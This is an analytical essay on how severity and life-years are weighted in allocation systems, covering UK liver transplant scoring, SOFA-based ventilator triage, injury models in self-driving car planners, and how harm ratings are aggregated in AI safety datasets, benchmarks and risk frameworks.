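Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the algorithm mostly measures how soon patients would die without a transplant. The transplant service's own simulation supports them. Before the launch, its statisticians took 1,287 registrations and 629 donors from 2013 and compared the existing system with three alternatives:

| Who gets the liver | Patients who died or became too ill | Patient-years of survival |
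|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Shortest survival without a transplant (need) | 48 | 5,187 |
| Longest survival after a transplant (utility) | 95 | 4,779 |
| Largest difference between the two (benefit) | 48 | 5,262 |

In the simulation, ranking by benefit saved no more people on the waiting list than ranking by need and added only 75 patient-years, or 1.4%. The totals average about four years per patient, so the simulation probably also stopped counting at five years. If so, it could not have shown what younger patients would lose under the new scheme.

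Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that told the service in 2015, before the scheme began, that a five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger people.

BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in 2023 that patients aged 26 to 39 had waited about 40 days longer than patients over 60 under the old system, and that the gap had grown to 156 days under the new one. An increase is expected from the arithmetic, though these averages don't prove that the cap caused all of it.

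### The transplant service's reply

Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The transplant service denied a similar claim about people under 40. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because they had the top score, and another 285 had received one by other routes. These figures show that young people can get a liver through the score, but they don't rule out that young people need to be sicker than older people to get one.

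The service's main defense is that it has to prevent deaths on the waiting list. This defense is stronger than it looks from the life-year arithmetic, because more livers will become available. In the example, the patient of 65 will die within a year without a transplant, while the patient of 30 can survive for three years and may get another offer in that time. Giving the first liver to the older patient could therefore save both. The argument weakens if the younger patient keeps losing offers to newly listed patients. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told BBC News that some of his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely.

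It is also unclear how many deaths the scheme has prevented. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies found it saved more lives than the old system. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives less impressive figures. In the years before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The new score may not fully explain the better or worse years, because the pandemic disrupted some of them and the score was introduced at the same time as the move from local to national offers.

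### An error about cancer and a review of the scheme

The score also contained a plain mistake in how it handled cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, criticized its lack of transparency and its treatment of people with liver cancer. Narayanan and colleagues explain that the developers had built separate models for patients with and without cancer. Changing only "no cancer" to "cancer" in a patient's record raised the predicted survival without a transplant, which lowered the score. For most of the scheme's first three years, patients with cancer rarely got livers through it.

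The service updated its estimates in October 2022 to correct this. In May 2023 it stopped factoring in whether patients without cancer were in hospital. Neither revision removed the five-year cap. The cancer fault needed only better statistics, because nobody defends a model in which cancer prolongs life. Longer records would make it possible to estimate survival beyond five years, but someone would still have to decide how many years to count.

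In April 2025 seven patient groups asked for more weight on the years gained after the first five. Their joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), also asked the service to count quality of life on the waiting list. One patient, who had a transplant at 27, had secretly planned suicide after two years of waiting. Counting such suffering would raise the priority of people who are very ill but not close to death. If it applied only to the time before the operation, it would not discount the lives of disabled people as a quality weight on survival does.

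A longer horizon might help young adults less than the groups hope. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who had a transplant with patients who did not, over a period much longer than five years. Transplants added 4.9 years of survival for people aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those over 70. The youngest group gained less than people in their fifties and sixties because so many young adults survived for years without a transplant. But this method also stops counting at a fixed point, so it leaves out part of what a young patient gains.

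PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to a draft from September 2025, shows that the official reviewers instead favored a score based on need, with measures beyond the risk of death. They also recommended an appeals process and advised against using age as an "unadjusted variable". A score based purely on need would not count the years after a transplant, so its designers would not have to choose a horizon for them. They would still have to decide how much an older patient's higher risk of dying soon should count.

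The old method remained in use in the meantime. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the policy in force from October 2025, still defines benefit as the difference between expected survival with and without the liver. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe appears to have co-written the 2023 critique.

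### Ranking patients for ventilators by organ failure

In spring 2020, US states prepared for a possible shortage of ventilators. Many of their plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that intensive care doctors developed in the 1990s to describe how sick a patient was. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total between 0 and 24.

| System | What doctors measure | 0 points | 4 points |
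|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen supplied | 400 or more | under 100, with breathing support |
| Clotting | Platelets, in thousands per microlitre | 150 or more | under 20 |
| Liver | Bilirubin, in mg/dL | under 1.2 | 12 or more |
| Circulation | Blood pressure and the drugs needed to maintain it | normal pressure | high doses of drugs |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale, from 3 to 15 | 15 | under 6 |
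| Kidneys | Creatinine, in mg/dL, or urine output | under 1.2 | 5 or more |

Patients with high totals are more likely to die in hospital, so the plans gave them lower priority. Four points for the kidneys count the same as four points for the brain, whether or not the two predict death equally well.

Some plans also included life expectancy after leaving hospital. In a widely copied policy from the University of Pittsburgh, patients received one to four points for their SOFA score, and early versions added two or four more for conditions likely to shorten their lives. Patients with the lowest totals had priority. A patient with a SOFA score of 5 got one point, but a serious long-term illness could raise this to three, the same total as an otherwise healthy patient with a SOFA score of 10, who was much more likely to die in hospital.

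Hospitals rarely, if ever, used these rules to refuse anyone a ventilator in 2020, so the evidence on race comes from the records of earlier patients. In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (2021), Ashana, Anesi and colleagues studied about 113,000 people with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among White patients. In a simulated triage plan, this error kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the top priority group. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) also found that ranking by SOFA could put Black patients behind White patients whose risk of death was no lower.

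Creatinine explains part of the error. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, and it can add points to the score even without acute kidney failure. Ashana and colleagues found that leaving creatinine out reduced the racial gap. Unlike the care-management algorithm, whose cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups, SOFA was wrong about the outcome it was supposed to predict, so a hospital could have found this bias by comparing predicted deaths with actual ones.

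### The civil-rights complaints

Disability organizations filed complaints with the civil-rights office at HHS about several state plans. An older Alabama plan had allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities, and the state agreed in April 2020 to stop using it. Pennsylvania changed its plan the same month, dropping a list of conditions that lowered a patient's priority and requiring doctors to assess each patient individually.

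Under the agreements with Tennessee in June and Utah in August, both states stopped using long-term life expectancy to rank patients and compared only their short-term risk of death. Because the states made these changes by agreement, no court ruled on whether a longer time horizon was illegal.

HHS also wanted hospitals to adjust SOFA for some disabled patients. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which is part of SOFA, gives up to 4 points for opening the eyes, 5 for speech and 6 for movement. A fully alert person whose disability prevents intelligible speech might get 4 + 2 + 6 = 12 instead of 15, which adds two points to their SOFA score. They would appear more likely to die because of a disability that had no effect on their chance of surviving. The remedy is to compare each patient with their own usual condition, which means choosing a different baseline.

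### No horizon treats every group alike

Suppose two patients will die without a ventilator and only one is available. With it, the first patient, who has a disability that shortens life, has an 80% chance of leaving hospital alive and would then live four more years. The second has a 60% chance and would then live 30 more years. If the hospital ranks patients by their chance of surviving to discharge, the disabled patient gets the ventilator. If it ranks them by expected years of life, the second patient gets it, with 18 years (0.6 × 30) against 3.2 (0.8 × 4). Ranking by years would usually disadvantage older patients too, because they also tend to have fewer years left.

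Counting survival over a longer period would help many young people on the liver list, but it could hurt those whose other conditions shorten their lives. Sarah Meredith, whose case the *Financial Times* and BBC News reported, was 31 and needed a liver because of a complication of cystic fibrosis. Counting twenty years of survival might raise her score because she is young and lower it because she has cystic fibrosis, and the net effect would depend on how long her doctors expected her to live.

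Choosing a short horizon is also a value judgment, because it ignores most of what a young person loses by dying. It can still put older and disabled patients last if they are less likely to survive the next few weeks. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told BBC News that any change in favor of one group "will inevitably disadvantage another group". That is true when the supply of livers is fixed, but it doesn't justify keeping a five-year horizon in particular.

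The liver score got its horizon because five years of records were available, but that does not justify putting a patient who would gain 11 years ahead of one who would gain 32. There are better reasons for choosing a horizon. Doctors can predict death in the next few weeks more reliably than death in twenty years, which favors a short horizon in an emergency. Nielsen's argument that a health service should save as much life as it can, without judging its quality, favors a long one. The agreements with Tennessee and Utah ruled out that approach for ventilators because of its effect on disabled people.

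## Injury estimates in self-driving cars

A self-driving car may have a fraction of a second to estimate how badly it could hurt someone, and it has no medical records to go on. Its sensors can distinguish a cyclist from a truck and measure how fast each is moving. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned measurements like these into an estimate of harm and used it to choose the car's path. Their planner repeats four steps as the car drives:

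1. It generates many possible paths and calculates the risk that each one poses to every road user nearby.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the planner can use it only if no better path exists.
3. It scores the paths at the best available level for risk, progress and comfort. If no path is fully valid, only risk counts.
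4. The car follows the path with the lowest score.

The risk to each road user is the probability of a collision multiplied by an estimate of the harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will go.

### The harm model

To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how abruptly a collision would change each party's velocity. For party A, hit by party B, this change is:

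Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is standing still, at 10 meters per second, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 meters per second and the car's by only 0.5. A second equation converts this change into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from US government crash data using logistic regression, a standard way to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted the model separately for protected road users, such as people in cars and trucks, and unprotected ones, such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c_area depends on where the impact occurs.

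H is the probability of at least one injury rated 3 ("serious") or higher on a six-point medical scale. A broken thigh bone can therefore count as much as a fatal head injury. The researchers chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but counting the two equally is also a value judgment.

They also excluded age, gender and quality of life, citing the requirements of ethics committees and the law in many countries. The planner therefore does not weight health states or count life years.

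### Four rules for distributing risk

Once the planner has a risk for each person, it has to compare paths that endanger different people. Its score for risk combines four rules:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- **J_B, the Bayes principle,** is the average risk across all road users.
- **J_E, the equality principle,** is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
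- **J_M, the maximin principle,** is based on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **J_R, the responsibility principle,** reduces how much the planner counts the risk to people who helped to create the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

The weights w determine how much each rule matters. Geisslinger and colleagues gave the rules equal weight in their tests, but said the final values should come from a social consensus.

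A planner that gives equal weight to average risk and inequality can choose a path that is worse for one person and no better for anyone else. Suppose one path gives the car's passenger a risk of 1% and a cyclist a risk of 5%, while another gives both of them 5%. The paths are otherwise alike, and nobody is at fault. The first path scores 3 for average risk and 4 for inequality, a total of 7. The second scores 5 and 0, a total of 5, so the planner chooses it. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. A smaller weight on equality would avoid the problem here, but would also do less to protect a cyclist who bears most of the risk.

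In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticized the planner's use of ethical principles. According to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they objected that some principles are taken out of context and can directly conflict.

### Results in simulation

In 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility rule because the simulated road users did not react to the car.

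Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the risks to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the risks to the car were similar. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car, because a collision hurts them more. In the simulated crashes, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about the same total harm under both planners, which the researchers attribute partly to the small number of accidents.

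Total harm can also fall while harm to one group rises. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, modified the planner to give more weight to total risk and changed how it predicts movement. In 2,000 scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16, but harm to pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45, or from 14% to 19% of the total. Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on total risk may be responsible, but they also changed the prediction method, so the experiment can't separate the two possible causes.

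Tolksdorf and colleagues object that earlier planners estimate risk only from the car's point of view. A driver with a self-driving car in their blind spot is less able to predict its movements than it is to predict theirs. Their planner estimates the risk from both sides and minimizes the average. Compared with a planner that used only the car's perspective, it reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% in 683 simulated scenarios, and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. A version that used only other people's perspectives produced the highest overall risk, because it put the car in so much danger.

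These results all come from simulations of research software, so they are not evidence of how the robotaxis now on public roads weigh injuries.

### A steering system that minimizes injury costs

Geisslinger's planner balances several rules, but a simpler design adds up the injuries for each option and picks the option with the smallest total. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) presents such a system for a car that can no longer avoid a crash and must either hit a rigid barrier, which endangers its occupants, or steer into a group of pedestrians.

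The system measures danger to pedestrians by the speed of impact and danger to occupants by how far the front of the car crumples. It converts both into a cost per person and multiplies by the number of people:

| Speed at which the car hits a pedestrian | Crumpling when the car hits the barrier | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 0.27 m | 1 |
| 25 mph | 0.42 m | 4 |
| 35 mph | 0.58 m | 36 |
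| 45 mph | 0.73 m | 576 |
| 55 mph | 0.89 m | 14,400 |

Pickering and Burnham set the severity weights by squaring the factorials of the numbers 1 to 5, rather than using injury data. They did this so that severe collisions would count for far more than mild ones. One person in the most severe category counts as much as 25 people in the second most severe.

Each row also equates a pedestrian's injuries with an occupant's. In a 35 mph crash test, the modelled car crumpled by 0.56 meters, within the 0.59 meters it can absorb before the passenger cabin starts to deform. The table gives the car's occupants nearly the same cost as pedestrians struck at 35 mph, who have no cabin around them.

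In the paper's main example, a car with two occupants is traveling at 20 meters per second and can steer into either a barrier or two pedestrians, both 10 meters ahead. Braking slows it to 17.3 meters per second, or about 39 mph, before impact. By the paper's equations, hitting the pedestrians has a cost of about 238 each, or 476 in total. Hitting the barrier would crumple the car by 0.69 meters, at a cost of about 417 per occupant, or 834 in total. A system that minimizes this cost would steer into the pedestrians, even though Pickering and Burnham assume that everyone's life has equal value.

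### Germany's rule against distinguishing people

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules for automated driving. One prohibits "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)" in unavoidable accidents. The same rule allows general programming to reduce the number of injuries, but people who help create the risks of traffic "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". Steering into two bystanders to spare the car's occupants would appear to break this rule.

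Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, defended the ban in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he said the car should not decide based on personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

The German government's bill on autonomous driving, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2021), included a similar requirement. If a car cannot avoid endangering one life or another, its accident-avoidance system must not weight lives differently based on personal characteristics. The law took effect in July 2021.

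It is less clear whether these rules forbid using age to predict an injury. A car could give every death the same weight and still calculate that an older person is more likely to die. The bill's ban on "weighting" might permit this, but the commission's ban on "any distinction" seems to exclude it. Both bans apply only when harm is unavoidable. In ordinary driving, the commission wants cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which could be a reason to slow down more for someone who looks frail. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude age from the single harm model they use in all situations, which goes further than the commission's rule requires.

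### The effect of leaving out age

Older pedestrians are more likely to die than younger ones when a car hits them at the same speed. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, analyzed 422 people aged 15 and over who were hit by vehicles in six US cities between 1994 and 1998. A 70-year-old hit at 25 mph had about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. Streetsblog USA's *3 Graphs That Explain Why 20 MPH Should Be the Limit* (2016), which draws on the same research, gives the risk of death from a 20 mph impact as 7% for the average pedestrian and 13% for a 70-year-old.

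A model that doesn't take age into account assigns an older person and a younger person a risk close to the average in its data, so it underestimates the danger to the older person and overestimates the danger to the younger one.

Suppose a car has only two possible paths. Path 1 has a 10% chance of hitting a 70-year-old woman, and path 2 has a 15% chance of hitting a 30-year-old man. At the car's speed, a collision would have a 24% chance of killing the woman and an 8% chance of killing the man. A model that doesn't include age uses a 12% chance of death for both. The woman would otherwise live another 15 years and the man another 50.

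| What the car minimizes | Path 1, toward the woman | Path 2, toward the man | Path chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, without age in the model | 10% × 12% = 1.2% | 15% × 12% = 1.8% | 1 |
| Deaths, with age in the model | 10% × 24% = 2.4% | 15% × 8% = 1.2% | 2 |
| Life years lost, with age in the model | 2.4% × 15 = 0.36 years | 1.2% × 50 = 0.60 years | 1 |

Adding age to the model protects the woman if the car minimizes deaths, but not if it minimizes lost life years. The model without age also sends the car toward her, which is a mistake when the goal is to minimize deaths, because path 1 is actually twice as likely to kill someone.

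The three objectives also differ in how strongly they protect the woman. Without age, the car avoids whichever person it is more likely to hit. If it uses age to minimize deaths, it avoids her unless it is more than three times as likely to hit the man on the other path. If it minimizes lost life years, the expected loss is 3.6 years from hitting her (24% × 15) and 4 from hitting him (8% × 50), so she gets slightly less protection than under the model without age. Her greater risk of dying almost makes up for her shorter life expectancy, but if she had only ten years left, the expected loss from hitting her would fall to 2.4 years.

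Leaving age out is therefore also a choice that affects age groups unequally, but there are good reasons for it. The software would otherwise have to estimate people's ages from camera images, and some estimates would be wrong. A later version could also use those estimates to count the years of life each person stood to lose. Many people would object to a machine that sorted pedestrians by age, even if the sorting usually helped the older ones.

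One compromise would be to use an older person's injury risk for everybody. In the example, the car would assume a 24% risk of death for both pedestrians. It would still take path 1, so the change would not help the woman when the car had to choose between her and the man. In ordinary driving, however, the car would slow down or leave more room around all pedestrians without classifying any of them, though journeys would take longer. Pickering and Burnham instead used a published risk curve for a 40-year-old for all pedestrians, which is likely to underestimate the risk for someone of 70.

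The choice of crash data can affect a risk estimate as much as the pedestrian's age. In Tefft's American data, the average risk of death reached 10% at 23 mph. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety cites German studies in which the risk reached 10% at about 35 mph (56 km/h). The countries' vehicles differ, and the American crashes are older. A car whose planner was fitted to the German data could drive considerably faster past the same pedestrian before reaching the same estimated risk.

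### Possible proxies for age and income

A harm model that doesn't use age as an input might still treat age groups differently if it uses the type of road user. The European Commission (2015) reports that walking is particularly important for children under 12 and adults aged 75 and over, so a severity weight for pedestrians affects these groups more than most. This should benefit them in Geisslinger's planner, because the model predicts more harm to unprotected people and the planner is designed to avoid that harm. A system that put its passengers first would disadvantage them.

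The responsibility rule could reduce protection for children and people with dementia. A child who runs into the road, for example, may be breaking a traffic rule, and the planner would then give less weight to part of the child's risk. This is an inference from the formula, since the researchers did not test the rule. They acknowledge that the rule would not distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

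When a heavy vehicle hits a light one, the people in the light one are far more likely to be seriously hurt, according to the European Commission. Geisslinger's equation reflects this, so minimizing harm favors steering toward the heavier vehicle. The responsibility rule also favors this, because it assigns more responsibility to heavier vehicles. The effects on income groups are conjecture. If poorer people drive lighter cars, mass could be a proxy for income that works to their advantage. But if they also drive older cars that protect them less well, the model would underestimate their injuries, because it has no input for a car's age or safety equipment.

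The striking vehicle's mass has little effect on a pedestrian's injuries, because even a small car is far heavier than a person. IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* explains that the height of the front end matters more, since it determines where the vehicle hits the body. Geisslinger's equations do not include this height.

In a well-known thought experiment, a self-driving car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimizes injury would hit the rider with the helmet, and so penalize that rider for taking more care. Geisslinger's model has no input for helmets, so it would not make this distinction. If a later model included helmet use, and helmet use varied with age or income, the model could shift risk between age or income groups, but this is conjecture.

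## Ratings of severity in AI safety data and risk frameworks

Designers of self-driving cars can estimate injuries from crash records, but nobody keeps comparable records of how a chatbot's answers affect the people who read them. Developers therefore ask people, or other language models, to rate how harmful a request or an answer is. They combine the ratings for each item into a single severity weight, usually by averaging them or taking a majority vote. They use these weights to train filters that block requests and reward models that score a chatbot's answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Risk frameworks, which rank the dangers of AI so that governments and companies can decide what to address first, also use severity weights based on similar ratings.

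### How a majority label hides a minority's judgment

Suppose five raters, A to E, score six requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful), and a score of 50 or more counts as a vote to label the request "harmful". Requests 1 to 3 ask for jokes about disabled people, and requests 4 to 6 ask how locks work. Only rater E has a disability.

| Request | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Majority label |
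|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (joke) | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 | **90** | 34 | harmless |
| 2 (joke) | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | **95** | 35 | harmless |
| 3 (joke) | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | **90** | 34 | harmless |
| 4 (lock) | **80** | 20 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 34 | harmless |
| 5 (lock) | 20 | 20 | **85** | 30 | 20 | 35 | harmless |
| 6 (lock) | 20 | **80** | 10 | 40 | 20 | 34 | harmless |

Raters label every request "harmless" by four votes to one. A different rater objects to each lock question, perhaps after misreading it, but the objections to all three jokes come from the same rater, a member of the group the jokes mock. The labels don't record this difference, so a filter trained on them would learn to let the jokes through.

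An average reflects E's opinion slightly more than a vote does. If disabled people score the jokes at about 90 and everyone else at about 20, the average is 20 + 70p, where p is the share of raters who are disabled. If one rater in five is disabled, the average is 34. It would reach 50 only if disabled people made up about 43% of raters, and a majority vote would change only if they made up more than half. Hiring 500 raters would cancel out the stray scores on the lock questions, but the jokes would still average 34 with the same share of disabled raters. Oregon's telephone survey had a similar imbalance between people who had used a walker or wheelchair and everyone else.

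Combining ratings is still useful because people get tired, misread questions and use the scale in different ways. If their errors are independent, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so an average of 25 scores has about one fifth the error of a single score. A company also needs a consistent rule. If any one rater could veto a request, the filter would block the lock questions as well as the jokes.

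Large panels are also expensive. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated 150 requests, at $15 an hour. The median rater took 65 minutes, so the ratings cost roughly $11 per request. At that rate, rating all 62,612 requests the researchers had generated would have cost nearly $700,000, compared with about $34,000 for five raters per request.

### How much the raters' traits matter

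Li and colleagues took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety test, had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to clearly harmful, and selected 150, most of them borderline. Raters imagined that an AI assistant would give a helpful and accurate reply, and scored the harm from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across borders).

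The researchers tested how well different kinds of information could account for the variation in the scores:

| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Features of the request, such as the type of harm and the values at stake | 27.3% |
| Raters' traits | 2.3% |
| Raters' traits and combinations of those traits | 6.9% |
| Features of the request and raters' traits together | about 30% |

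The content of a request therefore affected its rating far more than the rater's measured traits did. Raters gave higher scores to requests involving self-harm, crime or harm to children than to those involving psychological or social harm. A filter trained on these scores could treat insults and stereotypes as minor, which would most affect the groups they target most often.

On average, people who had experienced more abuse online or who used social media more gave higher scores, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Some traits also affected how much weight raters gave to particular harms. In the table, a positive number means that people with the trait gave the harm more weight than other raters did, and a negative number means less weight.

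| Raters' trait | Type of harm | Difference in weight |
|---|---|---|
| White | Harm to children | 0.034 |
| White | Criminal activities | 0.032 |
| White | Self-harm | 0.031 |
| Straight | Harm to children | 0.034 |
| Straight | Discrimination | −0.022 |
| More liberal | Harm to children | 0.032 |
| Older | Psychological harm | −0.026 |
| More religious | Sexual content | 0.020 |
| Higher income | Self-harm | −0.017 |

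The result for discrimination fits the idea that people take a harm more seriously when it could happen to them. But all these differences are tiny, too small to guess a person's opinion from their race or sexuality. The coefficients are in standard deviations, and scores between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation much above 50. Even the largest coefficient in the study, 0.036, therefore amounts to less than two points when the rater is one standard deviation higher on the trait and the request is one standard deviation higher on the harm. There were also hundreds of possible pairings of traits and harms, so some of the weakest results may be due to chance.

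The raters disagreed even though the demographic effects were small. Given 100 of one person's scores, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. With the group's average scores instead, the error was 25 points, barely below the 26 points with no examples. Individuals therefore differed in stable ways that broad demographic traits mostly did not explain, although some people may simply give higher numbers to everything.

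The study also provides little evidence about the disabled rater in the invented example, because the ten demographic traits it analyzed did not include disability. The researchers reduced race to White or not White because most raters were White. A small group could also disagree strongly about a few requests without changing the overall figures much.

### Severity in safety benchmarks

Developers also use judgments of harm in safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of how often a model behaves badly. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. These rates give every failure the same weight, whether the model wrote a rude poem or explained how to poison someone. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave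 a principled basis for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 relied on their designers' judgment or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason.

Yu and colleagues also cite earlier research, co-written by two of them, on systematic disagreement between demographic groups about how harmful the same scenario is. They call this "signal, not noise", because it reveals whose values a benchmark favors, and they want designers to state whose values they used. This is good advice, but the results from Li and colleagues suggest that a designer who balanced raters by race and gender could still average away most of the disagreement between individuals.

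A weight can also enter through the frequency of a harm. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each type of request by how common that type is in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of test requests for hateful or toxic content and 19.4% of those for sexual content. Such requests made up 0.14% and 5.93% of a large sample of real conversations, so the estimated rates of exposure are:

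- **Hateful or toxic content:** 0.049 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.00007 per request
- **Sexual content:** 0.194 × 0.0593 ≈ 0.0115 per request

The second figure is about 170 times the first. These figures are useful for estimating how often each problem occurs, but a developer who set priorities by them alone would be counting one hateful answer as no worse than one sexual answer. Abuse aimed at a small group could then rank low because few people ask for it. The researchers warn that frequency is not the same as risk and that severity must also be counted.

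In a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental health problems, researchers worked with experts to convert four levels of need into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One case at the highest level therefore counts as much as ten at the second-lowest. With equal steps between the levels, it would count as much as three. Readers can see the weights and substitute their own if they disagree.

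### Ranking harm by who suffers it

*AI Harmonics* measures severity by asking who suffered the harm. Its data come from 816 expert annotations of AI incidents, which record the type of harm and the group affected. The paper then ranks nine groups from least to most severe:

| Rank | Group harmed |
|---|---|
| 9 | General public |
| 8 | Government and public sector |
| 7 | Vulnerable groups |
| 6 | Users |
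| 5 | Workers |
| 4 | Investors |
| 3 | Business |
| 2 | Subjects |
| 1 | Artists and content creators |

"Vulnerable groups" includes women, children, disabled people, and ethnic and religious minorities. Harm to them ranks below harm to politicians and civil servants. "Subjects" are people, such as patients, students and immigrants, who are the targets of a system they have little or no control over. Harm to them ranks below harm to businesses and investors.

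The paper defines the score for each type of harm as the area under a curve, but with nine groups it reduces to a simple formula:

Score = (R − 0.5) / 9

R is the average rank of the groups harmed. Political and economic harm has the highest score, 0.85, which means an average rank of about 8.2. Physical harm scores 0.73 and financial harm 0.51. The formula does not include how badly anyone was hurt, so loss of life and damage to property, which are both physical harms, count equally if the same group suffers them.

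The method in *AI Harmonics* averages ranks, which treats the gaps between them as equal, although according to the paper it needs only an order and makes no assumption about the size of the gaps. Ten incidents that harm vulnerable groups get the same score as five that harm workers and five that harm the general public, because both sets have an average rank of 7. If harm to workers were only slightly less serious than harm to vulnerable groups, and harm to the public far more serious, the two sets should not get the same score.

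Reversing the order turns a score of s into 1 − s. Political and economic harm would fall from first place to last, with its score dropping from 0.85 to 0.15, and financial harm would rise from last to first with 0.49. Few people would defend the reversed order, since it puts artists at the top and the general public at the bottom. But a much smaller change can also reverse the priority of two types of harm. Suppose each type has ten incidents. In the first, eight affect vulnerable groups and two affect users. In the second, eight affect the government and two affect the general public. The alternative order moves vulnerable groups to rank 9, the general public to 8 and the government to 7.

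| Who was harmed | Score with the published order | Score with vulnerable groups first |
|---|---|---|
| 8 vulnerable groups, 2 users | (6.8 − 0.5) / 9 = 0.70 | (8.4 − 0.5) / 9 = 0.88 |
| 8 government, 2 general public | (8.2 − 0.5) / 9 = 0.86 | (7.2 − 0.5) / 9 = 0.74 |

*AI Harmonics* reports that its rankings are robust, based on two tests. In the first, the researchers swapped randomly chosen neighboring ranks once, twice or five times, and the resulting harm rankings correlated with one another at 0.97 or higher. In the second, they randomly deleted up to 80% of the annotations, and the types of harm with the highest and lowest scores stayed the same. These tests are good evidence that the results don't depend on a few missing records or on whether investors rank just above or just below businesses.

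Random swaps are weak evidence about larger disagreements. Moving vulnerable groups to the top takes two particular swaps, which two random swaps would produce only once in 64 attempts. Reversing the whole order takes 36 swaps. The paper's calculation of the highest and lowest possible scores shows how much the order matters. Depending on the order, political and economic harm could score as low as 0.13 or as high as 0.86, so the published order is almost the best possible one for putting it first. Physical harm could also reach 0.86 under a different order.

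The paper's conclusion that political and physical harms need urgent attention depends on this order, and so would any policy based on that conclusion. The paper does label the order as illustrative and invite users to supply their own. Putting the general public first can also be defended, since harm to the public may affect more people, although the score counts annotations rather than victims.

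### Deaths and dollars on one scale

A risk framework can also rank groups indirectly, through the units it uses to measure harm. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to judge how likely 24 types of AI risk were to cause different levels of harm over five years. The top level, "catastrophic", starts at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, among other measures. These two thresholds equate one death with $100,000 in losses. A lower level, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million, or about $1 million per casualty.

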